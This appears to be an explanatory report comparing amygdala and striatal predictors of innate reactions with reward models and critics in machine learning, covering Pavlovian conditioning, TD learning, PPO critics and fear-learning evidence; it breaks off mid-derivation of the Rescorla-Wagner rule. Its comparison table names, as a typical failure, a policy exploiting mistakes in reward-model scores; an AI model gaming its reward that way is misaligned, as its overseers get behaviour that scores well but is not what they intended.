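# Brain predictors of innate reactions: reward models or critics?

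## Innate reactions, the circuits that predict them, and the question

Animals produce some reactions without learning them. Dogs salivate when food touches their tongues, and people flinch when something hits them in the face. The circuits behind these innate reactions lie mostly in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, and in the hypothalamus, a small region just above the brainstem. Circuits in the amygdala and the ventral striatum learn from experience to predict these reactions, and become active before they occur. Researchers have likened these predictors to two different parts of a machine-learning system: the reward model, a network that learns from graded examples to judge how good an outcome is, and the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead.

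The best-known case is salivation. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov rerouted dogs' salivary ducts to open on the outside of the cheek or chin, where he could count the drops. Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, describes a lecture demonstration in which saliva began to flow one or two seconds after food went into a dog's mouth. Every dog does this from birth. A dog also salivated to a beating metronome because the sound had regularly come before food. The flow began after nine seconds and came to eleven drops in 45 seconds, while the dog licked its lips and turned toward the place where food usually appeared.

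Even salivating at the sight of food has to be learned. Pavlov describes how a Dr Zitovich raised puppies on milk alone and found that they did not salivate when he showed them bread and meat at a few months old. After they had eaten bread and meat several times, the sight or smell made them salivate. A dog that has lost its cerebral hemispheres keeps only the inborn reflex, and it can starve beside a full bowl because it starts to eat only when food happens to touch its mouth or tongue.

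### The brainstem and what it lacks

"Brainstem" here includes the hypothalamus. The innate part of the dog's circuit is fairly simple. The review *The Role of Ghrelin, Salivary Secretions, and Dental Care in Eating Disorders* describes how signals from the mouth travel through the lower brainstem to the salivary nuclei, clusters of cells that drive the salivary glands.

Innate reactions can be much more elaborate than drooling. Pavlov counted instincts among them, such as a newly hatched chick's pecking at any speck it sees, and pointed out that a cat without cerebral hemispheres still usually lands on its feet. Tastes also trigger innate facial reactions. Sugar typically makes rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws, while bitter quinine makes them gape and rub their chins. Human infants make comparable expressions, according to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral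 pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, and researchers use these reactions to gauge how much an animal likes a taste while tasting it. The brainstem is also the source of primary rewards, which need no learning, such as the pleasantness of food or warmth.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, sharply separates this hardwired machinery from the part of the brain that "learns from scratch". *Two subsystems* puts more than 90 per cent of the brain in the learning part, including the cortex, the amygdala and the striatum. Adam Marblestone, in an essay on Byrnes's theory for *Asterisk*, adds that the hardwired part has its own senses. For instance, the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, detects movement, faces and threats without the visual cortex.

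The brainstem has no built-in category for metronomes. Byrnes explains why in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4: The short-term predictor*. The genome contains no information about which neurons will come to represent a pattern that the animal learns during its life, so it cannot hard-wire those neurons to the salivary glands. A learned circuit has to make the connection. The division between learned and built-in circuits may be less sharp than Byrnes describes. A commenter on the post suggested that evolution could preset a few connections inside the learned circuits, so that they work a little from birth. Byrnes doubts that human brains do this but mentions a possible case in the fruit fly, and argues that a few preset connections would not change the need for learning and teaching signals.

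### The amygdala and the ventral striatum

The amygdala is an almond-shaped structure in each temporal lobe. Most information enters it through the basolateral amygdala. *Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making* lists inputs to this part from the cortex, the sensory thalamus (a relay for the senses) and midbrain cells that release dopamine and related chemicals. The basolateral amygdala sends signals to the striatum, back to the cortex, and to the neighbouring central amygdala.

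The central amygdala is more directly connected to the body. It sends fibres to the hypothalamus, the lower brainstem and the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain area that helps to organise defensive behaviour. *Amygdalar involvement in respiratory dysfunction* explains that the central amygdala can use these connections to produce freezing and alter breathing and other automatic functions, though the review treats the division of the amygdala into an input part and an output part as a simplification. The central amygdala also connects with the brainstem's salivary centres, so there is at least a plausible route by which the sound of a metronome could make a dog salivate.

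The ventral striatum is the lower part of the striatum, a large mass of cells deep in the forebrain, and its main component is the nucleus accumbens. The accumbens gets its main input from the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region rich in dopamine cells, and also receives input from the prefrontal cortex, thalamus and hippocampus, according to *Functional neuroanatomy of dopaminergic arousal systems*. It sends outputs to the ventral pallidum, which relays them widely, and back to the midbrain, including the ventral tegmental area, so it influences the cells that supply it with dopamine.

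Different parts of the nucleus accumbens receive different inputs. *The nucleus accumbens shell* describes tracing studies in which the inner part of the shell (the accumbens's outer zone) received heavy input from the hippocampus, hypothalamus and amygdala. The core received input mostly from the cortex and regions that process smell, and almost none from the hypothalamus. If hardwired circuits in the hypothalamus send teaching signals straight to the accumbens, the inner shell seems a better place to look for them, and results from the core may not apply there.

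### The vocabulary of conditioning

Psychologists call this kind of learning Pavlovian or classical conditioning. The metronome is the cue and the food is the outcome. Salivating to food in the mouth is the innate reaction, and salivating to the metronome is the learned reaction. (Pavlov called the inborn reflex "unconditioned" and the acquired one "conditioned", and both terms are still common.) The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* gives other examples: a tone before a shock leads to freezing, a light before a puff of air leads to blinking, and a taste before nausea leads to avoidance of that taste. The cue and the outcome must have some stable relation in time. If an experimenter presents both equally often but scrambles their timing, the learned reaction does not grow.

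In purely Pavlovian learning, the outcome arrives whatever the animal does, while in instrumental learning, the other main kind, it depends on an action, such as pressing a lever. According to the handbook *Neurobiology of Sensation and Reward* (2011), a Pavlovian prediction signals that a reward is likely and triggers reflexes, but carries no information about which action would obtain the reward.

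Extinction is the fading of a learned reaction when the cue keeps appearing without the outcome. If the metronome beats repeatedly and no food follows, the dog gradually stops salivating. But Pavlov found that a well-established reaction returns by itself after a rest of minutes or hours. Some of what the dog learned therefore survives extinction, and any account of the predictor has to allow for that.

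Second-order conditioning is learning about a cue that is followed only by another cue, one already learned. In an experiment Pavlov credits to a Dr Frolov, a dog had already learned to salivate to a metronome. Frolov then held up a black square for ten seconds, waited fifteen seconds, and started the metronome without giving food. After several pairings, the dog also salivated to the square, although food had never followed it.

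### Reward, policy, labels and errors

A second set of terms comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by acting and seeing how well it does. At each step the program receives a reward, a single number that grades the present moment or outcome. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do. The aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, note that taking the largest reward at every step may not achieve this. A program that plays a game can use the score as its reward, but an animal has no such score, so circuits in its brain have to produce the reward.

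Discounting means valuing a reward less the later it comes. The discount factor, written gamma, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. With a gamma of 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 90 per cent of its full value, and a reward two steps away is worth 81 per cent. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* likens this to the animal having a one-in-ten chance of dying at each step before the next reward could arrive. With a gamma of 0, only the immediate reward counts.

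Supervised learning adjusts a predictor until its output comes close to a label, which is a teaching signal that comes from outside the predictor and does not depend on the predictor's output. Byrnes stresses that a label conveys much more than a reward. A label specifies what the output should have been, whereas a poor reward shows only that things went badly, so the learner must find something better by trial and error.

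Both kinds of learning can use prediction errors. A prediction error is the difference between a predictor's output and what the teaching signal indicates the output should have been. For example, a barista who expects two dollars in tips and gets one has an error of minus one dollar, and will expect less next time.

### Two explanations of one flinch

This report asks what the activity of a circuit in the amygdala or ventral striatum represents when it fires before a shock or food arrives. It could be a score that the circuit learned to assign from labels, as in a reward model, or an estimate of the discounted sum of future reward under the animal's current policy, as in a critic.

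Byrnes uses the example of a golfer who often hears someone shout "Fore!" half a second before a ball hits them in the face. Eventually the golfer flinches at the shout without meaning to. Two quite different circuits could cause this flinch, and it is surprisingly hard to tell them apart by watching the golfer.

Suppose first that the circuit trains on flinches. Whenever a ball lands, the brainstem produces an innate flinch and sends the predictor a signal that a flinch was due. The predictor then strengthens its connections from whatever inputs were active a moment earlier. These include the shout, so eventually the shout alone sets off the flinch. This is supervised learning, which is how Byrnes explains the case.

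The circuit might instead train on pain. The brainstem issues a negative reward when the ball hits the golfer, and the predictor learns to expect less total future reward after a shout. A fixed connection then triggers a flinch whenever the forecast is bad enough. The flinch looks exactly the same in both cases. Recording from the predictor with an electrode might not distinguish them either, since in both cases the cells would stay quiet at the shout before training, fire at it afterwards, and gradually stop firing if shouts were no longer followed by balls.

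The two circuits agree because the golfer's situation is simple. A single bad event follows the cue almost at once, so forecasting the next event is practically the same as forecasting everything to come. Similarly, *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* shows that a standard rule for learning to predict the next outcome and a standard rule for learning long-run value become identical when gamma is 0. To distinguish the circuits, an experimenter needs a situation where their forecasts differ, such as a cue that comes before two blows, or a food whose value has changed since the animal learned about it.

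Even if the golfer's circuit learns from labels, it is an unusual reward model. A reward model's output serves as the reward for training a policy, but this circuit's output moves the muscles of the face. "Reward model" and "critic" each imply several properties, and a brain circuit need not have all the properties of either.

### Four questions that can have separate answers

The circuit might predict one particular reaction, such as saliva or freezing, or how good or bad things are overall. Pavlov's dog salivated, licked its lips and turned its head in response to the same metronome. A single prediction of "good" might have triggered all three reactions, or each might have had its own predictor. Byrnes favours a large array of separate predictors, perhaps hundreds or more, one of which predicts overall goodness.

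A reward model learns from labels that come from outside it, here from the brainstem's response to the real food or the real shock, whereas a critic learns partly from its own later estimates. In Frolov's black square experiment, no food was there to supply a label. The dog's salivation to the metronome may have served as the teaching signal, but that salivation was a learned reaction. If the predictor being trained had helped to cause it, the signal depended on the predictor's own output and no longer counts as a label. Byrnes proposes a circuit that switches between labels and its own predictions, which places it on the border between a reward model and a critic.

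A predictor may cover the next fraction of a second, the next important event whenever that comes, or all future reward, with later amounts counting for less. How far ahead a prediction reaches is not enough to distinguish the last two, because a prediction of the next meal may reach hours ahead and still leave out every meal after it.

The output might drive a bodily reaction directly, as in the flinch. It might serve as a reward, so that the animal learns to repeat whatever raised it. Or it might be a running estimate that the brain compares with what actually happens, which is how a critic's output is usually used. The anatomy would allow one signal to be used in more than one of these ways, since both regions send their outputs to several places.

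The answers affect what these predictors can learn and how they fail. A predictor trained only on brainstem labels cannot learn about situations in which the brainstem doesn't respond, and it goes wrong where those labels are mistaken or missing. A critic also learns from its own later predictions, so it can pass what it has learned back to earlier and earlier cues, but it can spread its own errors in the same way.

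## How reward models and critics are trained and how they differ

Chatbot training is a good place to see how reward models and critics differ, because engineers often use both together. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model is the policy, each token is an action, and the aim is to produce answers that people like.

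*OpenRLHF* (2024), which presents software for this kind of training, describes three steps. Developers first train the language model to imitate example answers from people. They then copy the model, replace the copy's last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the copy as a reward model. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusts the language model a little at a time toward higher scores.

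PPO normally uses a critic as well. The reward model gives a finished answer one score, while the critic estimates at every token what that score will be if the policy continues writing as usual. These estimates help PPO identify which tokens mattered. If the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after a token, PPO makes that token more likely.

The two networks look so alike that engineers have often started the critic as a copy of the reward model. OpenAI did this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI chose a 6-billion-parameter reward model over a 175-billion-parameter one partly because the larger one trained less stably, which made it a worse starting point for the critic. Copying turned out to be a mistake for long answers because of a basic difference between the two networks.

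### Learning from comparisons

A reward model needs labels. For chat answers they usually come from comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as one of the simplest and most common forms of feedback. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person will prefer the first answer:

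P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice.

Suppose the model scores answer X at 2 and answer Y at 1. The formula then gives a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers X and a 27 per cent chance that they prefer Y. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks X and 1.31 if they pick Y. In both cases training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other, but the adjustment is nearly three times as large if the person picks Y.

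Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same losses, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. So this kind of reward model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the most common, has no natural zero. Its score for a single answer means little without another answer's score to compare it with.

Labels from the brainstem would be simpler than the comparisons used to train a chatbot's reward model, because a flinch has a size and doesn't need to be compared with another flinch. In both the chatbot and the golfer, the label comes from outside the predictor.

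### Learning from the next prediction

A critic estimates value, the discounted sum of all reward from now on. (Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, notes that work on human feedback also uses "value" for moral principles, and doesn't always distinguish the two meanings.) The sum depends on what the animal or program will do next, so each policy has its own value function.

Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, shows this with a simulated grid. Stepping off a cliff gives −100 points, reaching the goal gives 50, and every other step gives −1. When the program moved at random, squares near the cliff had low values even if they were close to the goal, because random moves often led off the cliff. When the program followed the best route, the same squares had high values. The rewards were identical in both cases, so a reward model's scores would have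 stayed the same, but the critic had to learn new values.

A critic could learn these numbers by waiting to see how everything turns out. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is quicker and relies on a simple fact. If values are correct, the value of the present situation equals the reward now plus gamma times the value of the next situation. Any mismatch is the TD error:

TD error = reward + gamma × V(next) − V(now)

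The critic then moves its estimate part of the way toward closing the gap:

new V(now) = old V(now) + learning rate × TD error

V(next) is also one of the critic's estimates, so early in training the critic corrects one guess with another. This is called bootstrapping. It works because the critic receives real reward at some steps, and accurate values spread backward from those steps.

### One meal, two evaluators

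Suppose an animal experiences cue A, then cue B, then food worth 1, and then the trial ends. Gamma is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and every prediction starts at 0.

The reward model gets a label at each moment: 0 for A and B, and 1 for the food. Its score for food rises to 0.5 after the first trial and 0.75 after the second, and eventually reaches 1. Its scores for A and B stay at 0, matching their labels, because nothing good is happening at those moments.

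On the critic's first trial, the error at A is 0 because there is no reward there and V(B) is still 0. At B, the food arrives and the error is 1, so V(B) rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the error at A is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so V(A) rises to 0.225. The error at B is now 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so V(B) rises to 0.75.

| Trial | Error at A | V(A) afterwards | Error at B | V(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
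| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| After many | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

After training, the reward model outputs 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for the food. The critic outputs 0.9 for A and 1 for B, then 0 once the food has come, because no more reward follows.

The golfer's predictor takes the shout as input and the flinch, half a second later, as its label. In the same way, even a predictor that learns purely from labels will learn to respond to B, as the critic does, if B comes only half a second before the food. But if A comes too early for the predictor to connect it with the food, the predictor never responds to A, whereas the critic's V(A) climbs to 0.9.

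### What a circuit predicts and how it learns

The TD equations don't require the signal to be reward. If goosebumps replace reward, the same equations produce a discounted forecast of future goosebumps. Richard Sutton and colleagues based their 2011 system, Horde, on this idea, and such forecasts are now called general value functions.

A brain circuit that learned to predict goosebumps this way would differ from a reward model because it would learn partly from its own later output. It would also differ from a critic of reward because its output would not indicate whether things were going well, since goosebumps come with both cold wind and beautiful music. So finding that an amygdala circuit bootstraps does not show that it predicts reward. A circuit can also predict one particular reaction without learning from labels.

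A critic can also learn to estimate future reward without bootstrapping. It waits until the trial ends, adds up the discounted reward that followed each cue, and uses that total, called a Monte Carlo target, as the training target. In the example, the target for A is 0.9 from the first trial, so V(A) rises to 0.45 on the first trial and 0.675 on the second. The final values are the same as with TD learning, but the learner has to keep a record of A until the food arrives.

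Many programs mix the two methods using a setting called lambda, which runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the targets depend only on the rewards that actually arrived. Lower settings give more weight to the critic's predictions along the way, which usually makes the targets less noisy but also adds the critic's errors to them.

TD and Monte Carlo learning give different results in second-order conditioning. Suppose V(B) has reached 1, and an experimenter presents a new cue, C, followed by B but no food. With TD learning, the error at C is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so V(C) rises to 0.45 on the first trial. Because the food is missing, V(B) falls to 0.5 and then 0.25, and V(C) starts to fall on the third trial. With Monte Carlo learning, V(C) would stay at 0 because no reward ever follows C. Frolov's experiment with the dog and the black square fits TD learning, but it doesn't show whether the dog's brain was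 predicting reward or only salivation.

### Reward models that are almost critics

The terms "reward model" and "critic" overlap for some systems. An outcome reward model scores only finished answers, for example by estimating the chance that a solution to a maths problem is correct. A perfect critic would give a finished answer the same score, because there is nothing left to predict. The two differ on partial answers, where the critic still has to predict the outcome.

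Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, showed what can go wrong when a critic starts as a copy of a reward model. They used such a critic to train a language model to reason at length before answering. The reward model had learned to score answers only at the final token. It tended to give unfinished answers low scores because they were incomplete, and the earlier the token, the lower the score. A proper critic would have predicted the score that the finished answer was likely to get.

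If the true chance of success is 0.6 throughout an answer, but the copied network outputs 0.2 near the start, 0.4 in the middle and 0.6 at the end, PPO treats the rising estimate as progress even though there was none. Early tokens get the most false credit because the whole rise comes after them. Training therefore favoured early tokens, and the language model's answers shrank until it had largely stopped reasoning before it answered.

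Process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately, are even closer to critics. The original version was trained on labels from human raters, who marked each step as correct or not. Human labeling is expensive, so researchers automated it. They had the language model finish a solution many times from a given step and used the share of correct endings as the target for that step.

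That share estimates expected future reward under the current policy, which is the definition of a value function. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) explicitly call it a value function in *Rewarding Progress* and argue that it is a poor reward, since a step can score highly just because the solution was already going well. In one of their examples, a search that keeps the highest-scoring steps keeps one that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and discards one that raises it by 0.20 from a worse position. They recommend rewarding the change in the chance of success, called the advantage.

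The scores also depend on which model finishes the solution. A very strong model can succeed from almost any starting point, so a step that merely restates the question scores as high as a real insight. Setlur and colleagues got better results by measuring progress with a separate model, which could even be weaker than the one being trained. Searching with their scores was over 8 per cent more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an outcome reward model. Earlier automated process rewards had gained only 1 to 2 per cent.

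An automated process reward model thus makes the same kind of prediction as a critic, but serves as a reward model because engineers use its predictions as rewards. Whether the brain also turns its predictions into rewards is a separate question. The model is trained without bootstrapping, because every target comes from a finished solution.

### How critics have fared in language models

Critics take a lot of memory and compute to train because, as *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, a critic is typically as large as the language model itself. The company DeepSeek had already dropped the critic in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average score replaces the critic's estimate. If four answers score 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75, so the three right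 answers are each 0.25 above it and the wrong one is 0.75 below. GRPO scales these differences and applies one number to each whole answer, so the step that solved the problem gets the same credit as the filler around it.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most open-source developers abandoned critics after GRPO worked well in DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. The usual complaints about critics were their memory use, complexity and unreliable estimates.

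Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance thought the critic was worth repairing, and their method, VC-PPO, makes two changes. Before the main training, they hold the language model fixed and train the critic on the model's answers until its predictions settle. They also use different values of lambda for the critic and the policy. PPO commonly used 0.95 for both. At that setting, a reward at the end of an answer has almost no weight in the target for a token 100 steps earlier (0.95 to the power of 100 is about 0.006), so that target consists almost entirely of the critic's own guesses. VC-PPO sets the critic's lambda to 1 so that it learns directly from the final result.

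They tested the repair on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the model solved 5.6 per cent of the problems when trained with ordinary PPO, 35.8 per cent with GRPO and 41.9 per cent with VC-PPO. With 16,000 tokens, GRPO reached 38.9 per cent and VC-PPO 48.8 per cent. The first change alone, without the separate lambda, reached 29.4 per cent at the 8,000-token limit, which is lower than GRPO, a method that uses no critic.

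A month later, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan et al., 2025) added further changes, including a policy lambda that adapts to the length of the answer. VAPO scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, against 50 for DAPO, a strong method without a critic, and 5 for ordinary PPO. Without the critic's early training the score fell to 11, and without the separate lambdas it fell to 33, so a bad critic clearly ruins performance. The ten-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence that a good critic is better than none, because VAPO also included changes unrelated to the critic. One of them, extra imitation of correct answers, added about six points by itself.

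Both repairs removed bootstrapping from the critic's training. The critic still predicted future reward under the current policy, but it learned from final results that came from outside the network, much as a reward model learns from labels.

### Practice in 2026

Most of the new critics of 2026 learn in the same way. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) show why in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. They trained a critic with a lambda of 0.99, so its targets contained some of its own earlier predictions. It soon scored almost perfectly on the usual measure of fit, but the language model's training remained unstable. The critic had become good at predicting targets it had helped to make, which was weak evidence of how well it predicted results. Training became steadier when they switched to the final reward as the target. Their full method, which sampled one answer per prompt, matched or beat a group-based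 method that sampled 16.

Learning from the final result also has a drawback, because every token in an answer gets the same target, whether it came before or after the decisive step. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the real chance of success partway through answers by having the language model finish them repeatedly. The chance often changed sharply from one step to the next, but the critic's estimate hardly changed.

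Their explanation is that when all the targets in an answer equal the same result, R, the average squared error is the squared gap between the critic's average prediction and R, plus the variance of the predictions within the answer. Take a correct answer (R = 1) for which the critic outputs 0.2 early on and 0.8 later. The average prediction is 0.5, so the squared gap is 0.25, and the variance is 0.09. The critic can remove that 0.09 by outputting 0.5 throughout, even if 0.2 and 0.8 were the true chances of success. Over many answers the correct values still give the lowest expected loss, but within each answer the loss pushes the predictions toward one another, and neighbouring tokens are so similar that training tends to move their values together. Applying the loss at just three well-spaced points per answer cut the error in the critic's estimates by between 11 and 36 per cent, depending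 on how far along the answer was.

Critics are back in use at large scale. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, a critic-based method that helped to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. SAO updates the critic twice for every update of the policy, so that the critic can keep up with the policy. In tests, a smaller model trained with SAO solved 29.8 per cent of a set of real software problems, compared with 27.0 per cent when trained with an improved GRPO. But SAO's performance may depend heavily on the critic's pretraining. *Li2SAO* (2026) reports that SAO's pretrained critic is not public. A lighter copy without it lagged well behind GRPO early in training, and did worse than GRPO on single-turn reasoning but better on tasks with many rounds of action.

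In the broadest comparison so far, Wei and colleagues ran more than 1,200 training runs on simulated control tasks, maths problems and tasks at a computer's command line. Training with a critic generally worked better when each update drew on few attempts, but the advantage faded as the number grew. On the command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, and the methods tied at 2,048. With 128 attempts, PPO matched what GRPO achieved with 512, in about a quarter of the computing time. Heavy bootstrapping in the policy's updates fared worst as the number of attempts grew. More attempts average out random noise but don't remove a systematic error in the critic.

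Animals are usually in the position where critics do best. They can't repeat the same situation many times and compare the results, and they encounter food and predators too rarely to waste a chance to learn from them. This is one reason a critic would be useful to a brain, though it doesn't show that brains have one.

Engineers' move away from bootstrapping is a poorer guide to biology. A chatbot gets a single reward at the end of its answer, so it is easy to wait for the result. Yuan and colleagues note that bootstrapping proved useful in tasks such as video games and simulated robots, where rewards keep accumulating and their total is noisy. An animal's life is more like these tasks because it has no final score to wait for.

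The table compares a standard reward model with a standard critic that learns by TD. The last row covers failures that need a fuller treatment.

| Property | Reward model | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | How good the present moment or finished outcome is | The discounted sum of reward from now on |
| Teaching signal | Labels from outside, such as people's choices | Reward plus gamma times its own next prediction |
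| How far ahead it reaches | No further than the outcome it scores | All later steps, with less weight on distant ones |
| Effect of a change in policy | The correct scores stay the same | The correct values change |
| Cue A, cue B, food | 0, 0, 1 | 0.9, 1, then 0 once the food has come |
| New cue followed by B without food | Learns nothing about the new cue | Value rises at first, then fades |
| Usual use of the output | Serves as the reward for training a policy | Serves as the expectation against which to compare results |
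| Typical failure | The policy exploits mistakes in the scores | Estimates that are too high spread to earlier situations |

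## The case that the brainstem labels examples for the amygdala

An engineer who trains a reward model can pay people to supply the labels. The amygdala has no human raters, so if it learns the same way, some other part of the brain must supply them. Byrnes and Marblestone think the brainstem does. Their argument has four premises:

1. Just after an event, the brainstem produces a signal that marks whether a reaction was called for.
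2. The signal reaches the amygdala.
3. Learning in the amygdala shrinks the gap between a predictor's output and the signal.
4. Each predictor gets a signal specific to one reaction.

There is good evidence that, for fear, a brainstem signal reaches the amygdala and drives learning there, but much less that each reaction has its own signal. Without separate signals, the amygdala might just be learning to predict how bad upcoming events will be.

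### The short-term predictor

Byrnes calls the golfer's flinch circuit a short-term predictor. Its context inputs carry whatever the rest of the brain is representing, such as the sound of a shout or the knowledge that one is playing golf. Its output triggers the flinch. The label, which he calls the supervisor, arrives a fraction of a second later.

In Byrnes's simplest version, an input gains strength only if it tends to fire a set time before the supervisor, say 0.3 seconds, so learning can work even if most of the context is irrelevant. Real synapses could do something similar with a "three-factor rule", in which a connection changes according to the activity and relative timing of the context cell, the output cell and the supervisor.

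A hardwired circuit could also trigger flinches, for instance whenever a shape in view grows rapidly. It would work from birth, but it could never learn to flinch at the entrance to a particular cave with a low ceiling. Byrnes thinks the brain has both hardwired circuits and ones that learn.

He also thinks the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, is full of short-term predictors. He roughly estimates that there are 300,000, dividing 15 million output cells by about 50 cells per predictor, a figure from mice. Supervised learning in the cerebellum is a mainstream idea, so his proposal for the amygdala doesn't need an exotic kind of learning. He complains that the cerebellum literature often leaves out where the right answer comes from. If synapses change after a "motor error", some circuit has to determine what counts as an error, and the same applies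 to learning in the amygdala.

Marblestone gave his version in an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. In his example, when something small and dark skitters toward a person, hardwired visual circuits make the person flinch and certain cells in the hypothalamus fire. A group of cells in the amygdala then learns to classify the preceding moments by whether a flinch is about to happen. Marblestone expects a similar classifier for every brainstem variable that matters, including whether the person is about to taste salt or ought to laugh.

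The classifier's inputs include learned concepts. If the cells that represent spiders help predict flinches, hearing the word "spider" can eventually set off the reaction too.

*Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* complicates this example. In this brain-imaging study, researchers told one group which cues would come with shocks and when the cues would swap roles, while another group had to learn this from experience. Responses in the striatum and part of the frontal cortex changed with the instructions, but responses in the amygdala followed the actual shocks in both groups. This fits a predictor that needs labels from real events, but it suggests that telling someone about a danger doesn't immediately retrain the amygdala. The result may not apply to a word like "spider", which already activates a well-trained concept.

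### A signal that a reaction was due

The best candidate for a source of fear labels is the periaqueductal grey (PAG), a midbrain area that helps organise defence. Yeh, Ozawa and Johansen (2021) report in *Functional organization of the midbrain periaqueductal gray for regulating aversive memory formation* that cells in one part of the PAG encode various forms of escape. Electrical stimulation of the upper (dorsal) PAG makes rats run, jump and try to escape, much as a shock to the feet does. So the activity of some brainstem cells indicates that a defensive reaction is under way.

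A useful label has to mark that the reaction was appropriate, though, which is harder. Suppose the golfer flinches at a shout and no ball arrives. Cells that fire with every flinch would still fire, and a label from them would mark the false alarm as correct. The brainstem needs evidence that doesn't depend on the reaction, such as pain in the face or food on the tongue. Byrnes proposes that the circuit defers to the predictor when there is no such evidence.

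Fear conditioning raises another difficulty, because a rat jumps and runs when shocked but freezes when it hears a tone that predicts a shock. A predictor trained to reproduce the reaction to the shock would make the rat jump at the tone. This problem doesn't appear in Pavlov's experiment because his dogs salivated to both the food and the metronome.

Byrnes's account still works if the brainstem sends a "freezing was called for" label after a shock, whatever the rat did during it. He defines the supervisor as what the output should have been, and he suggests that a mouse's freezing in terror would count as an error signal for a freezing predictor that had failed to anticipate it. But then the label is more than a record of the innate reaction, because the genome has to specify which reaction should come before which kind of event.

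### From the midbrain to the amygdala

Experimenters can teach an animal fear by stimulating the PAG instead of delivering a shock. Kincheski, Mota-Ortiz and colleagues (2012), in *The Dorsolateral Periaqueductal Gray and Its Role in Mediating Fear Learning*, paired the smell of amyl acetate with an injection of NMDA, a chemical that excites neurons, into the dorsolateral PAG. The animals learned to fear the smell. *Periaqueductal gray activates antipredatory neural responses in the amygdala of foraging rats* cites earlier experiments in which electrical stimulation of the dorsal PAG taught rats to fear tones and places.

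Johansen and colleagues (2010), in *Neural substrates for expectation-modulated fear learning in the amygdala and periaqueductal gray*, recorded from both regions while rats learned that a tone preceded a shock near the eye. When they inactivated the PAG with a drug, amygdala cells responded less to the shock, and the rats learned less about the tone.

The signal probably travels through the thalamus, though researchers dispute the exact path. A second route runs through the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay for pain that connects to the central amygdala. In *The lateral parabrachial nucleus is actively involved in the acquisition of fear*, Sato, Ito and colleagues (2015) manipulated this nucleus in mice and concluded that it takes an active part in fear learning. In humans, brain scans reported in *Distinct Processing of Aversive Experience in Amygdala Subregions* also showed responses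 to shocks, in both the basolateral amygdala and the part that includes the central amygdala.

This evidence makes a strong case that the brainstem trains the amygdala, but it does little to establish what the training signal represents. Stimulation that makes a rat bolt is presumably unpleasant, so the PAG might be sending a general signal that things are bad, which a critic would also need.

### Learning stops when the shock is expected

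Johansen and colleagues also found that cells in both the amygdala and the PAG responded less to a shock when the tone had predicted it. A prediction error would shrink in this way, but a label for the shock would be the same whether or not the shock was predicted.

Psychologists had inferred that errors drive this kind of learning from an effect called blocking, which Leon Kamin demonstrated in rats in the late 1960s. A rat first learns that a noise precedes a shock. The experimenter then presents the noise and a light together, again followed by the shock. When the light later appears alone, the rat shows little fear of it. A rat that skips the first stage fears the light much more. Both rats see the light followed by a shock equally often, but the first rat already expects the shock when it hears the noise, so there is little error to drive learning about the light.

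Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner captured this in a learning rule in 1972. Let xᵢ be 1 when cue i is present and 0 when it is absent, and let wᵢ be the strength of the animal's association between that cue and the shock. The prediction V adds up the strengths of all the cues present:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Let λ be the label, which here stands for the size of the shock. A supervised learner tries to make the squared error as small as possible:

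E = ½(λ − V)²

The slope of E with respect to wᵢ is −(λ − V)xᵢ. To reduce the error, the learner changes each strength by a small step in the opposite direction, with α setting the size of the step:

change in wᵢ = α(λ − V)xᵢ

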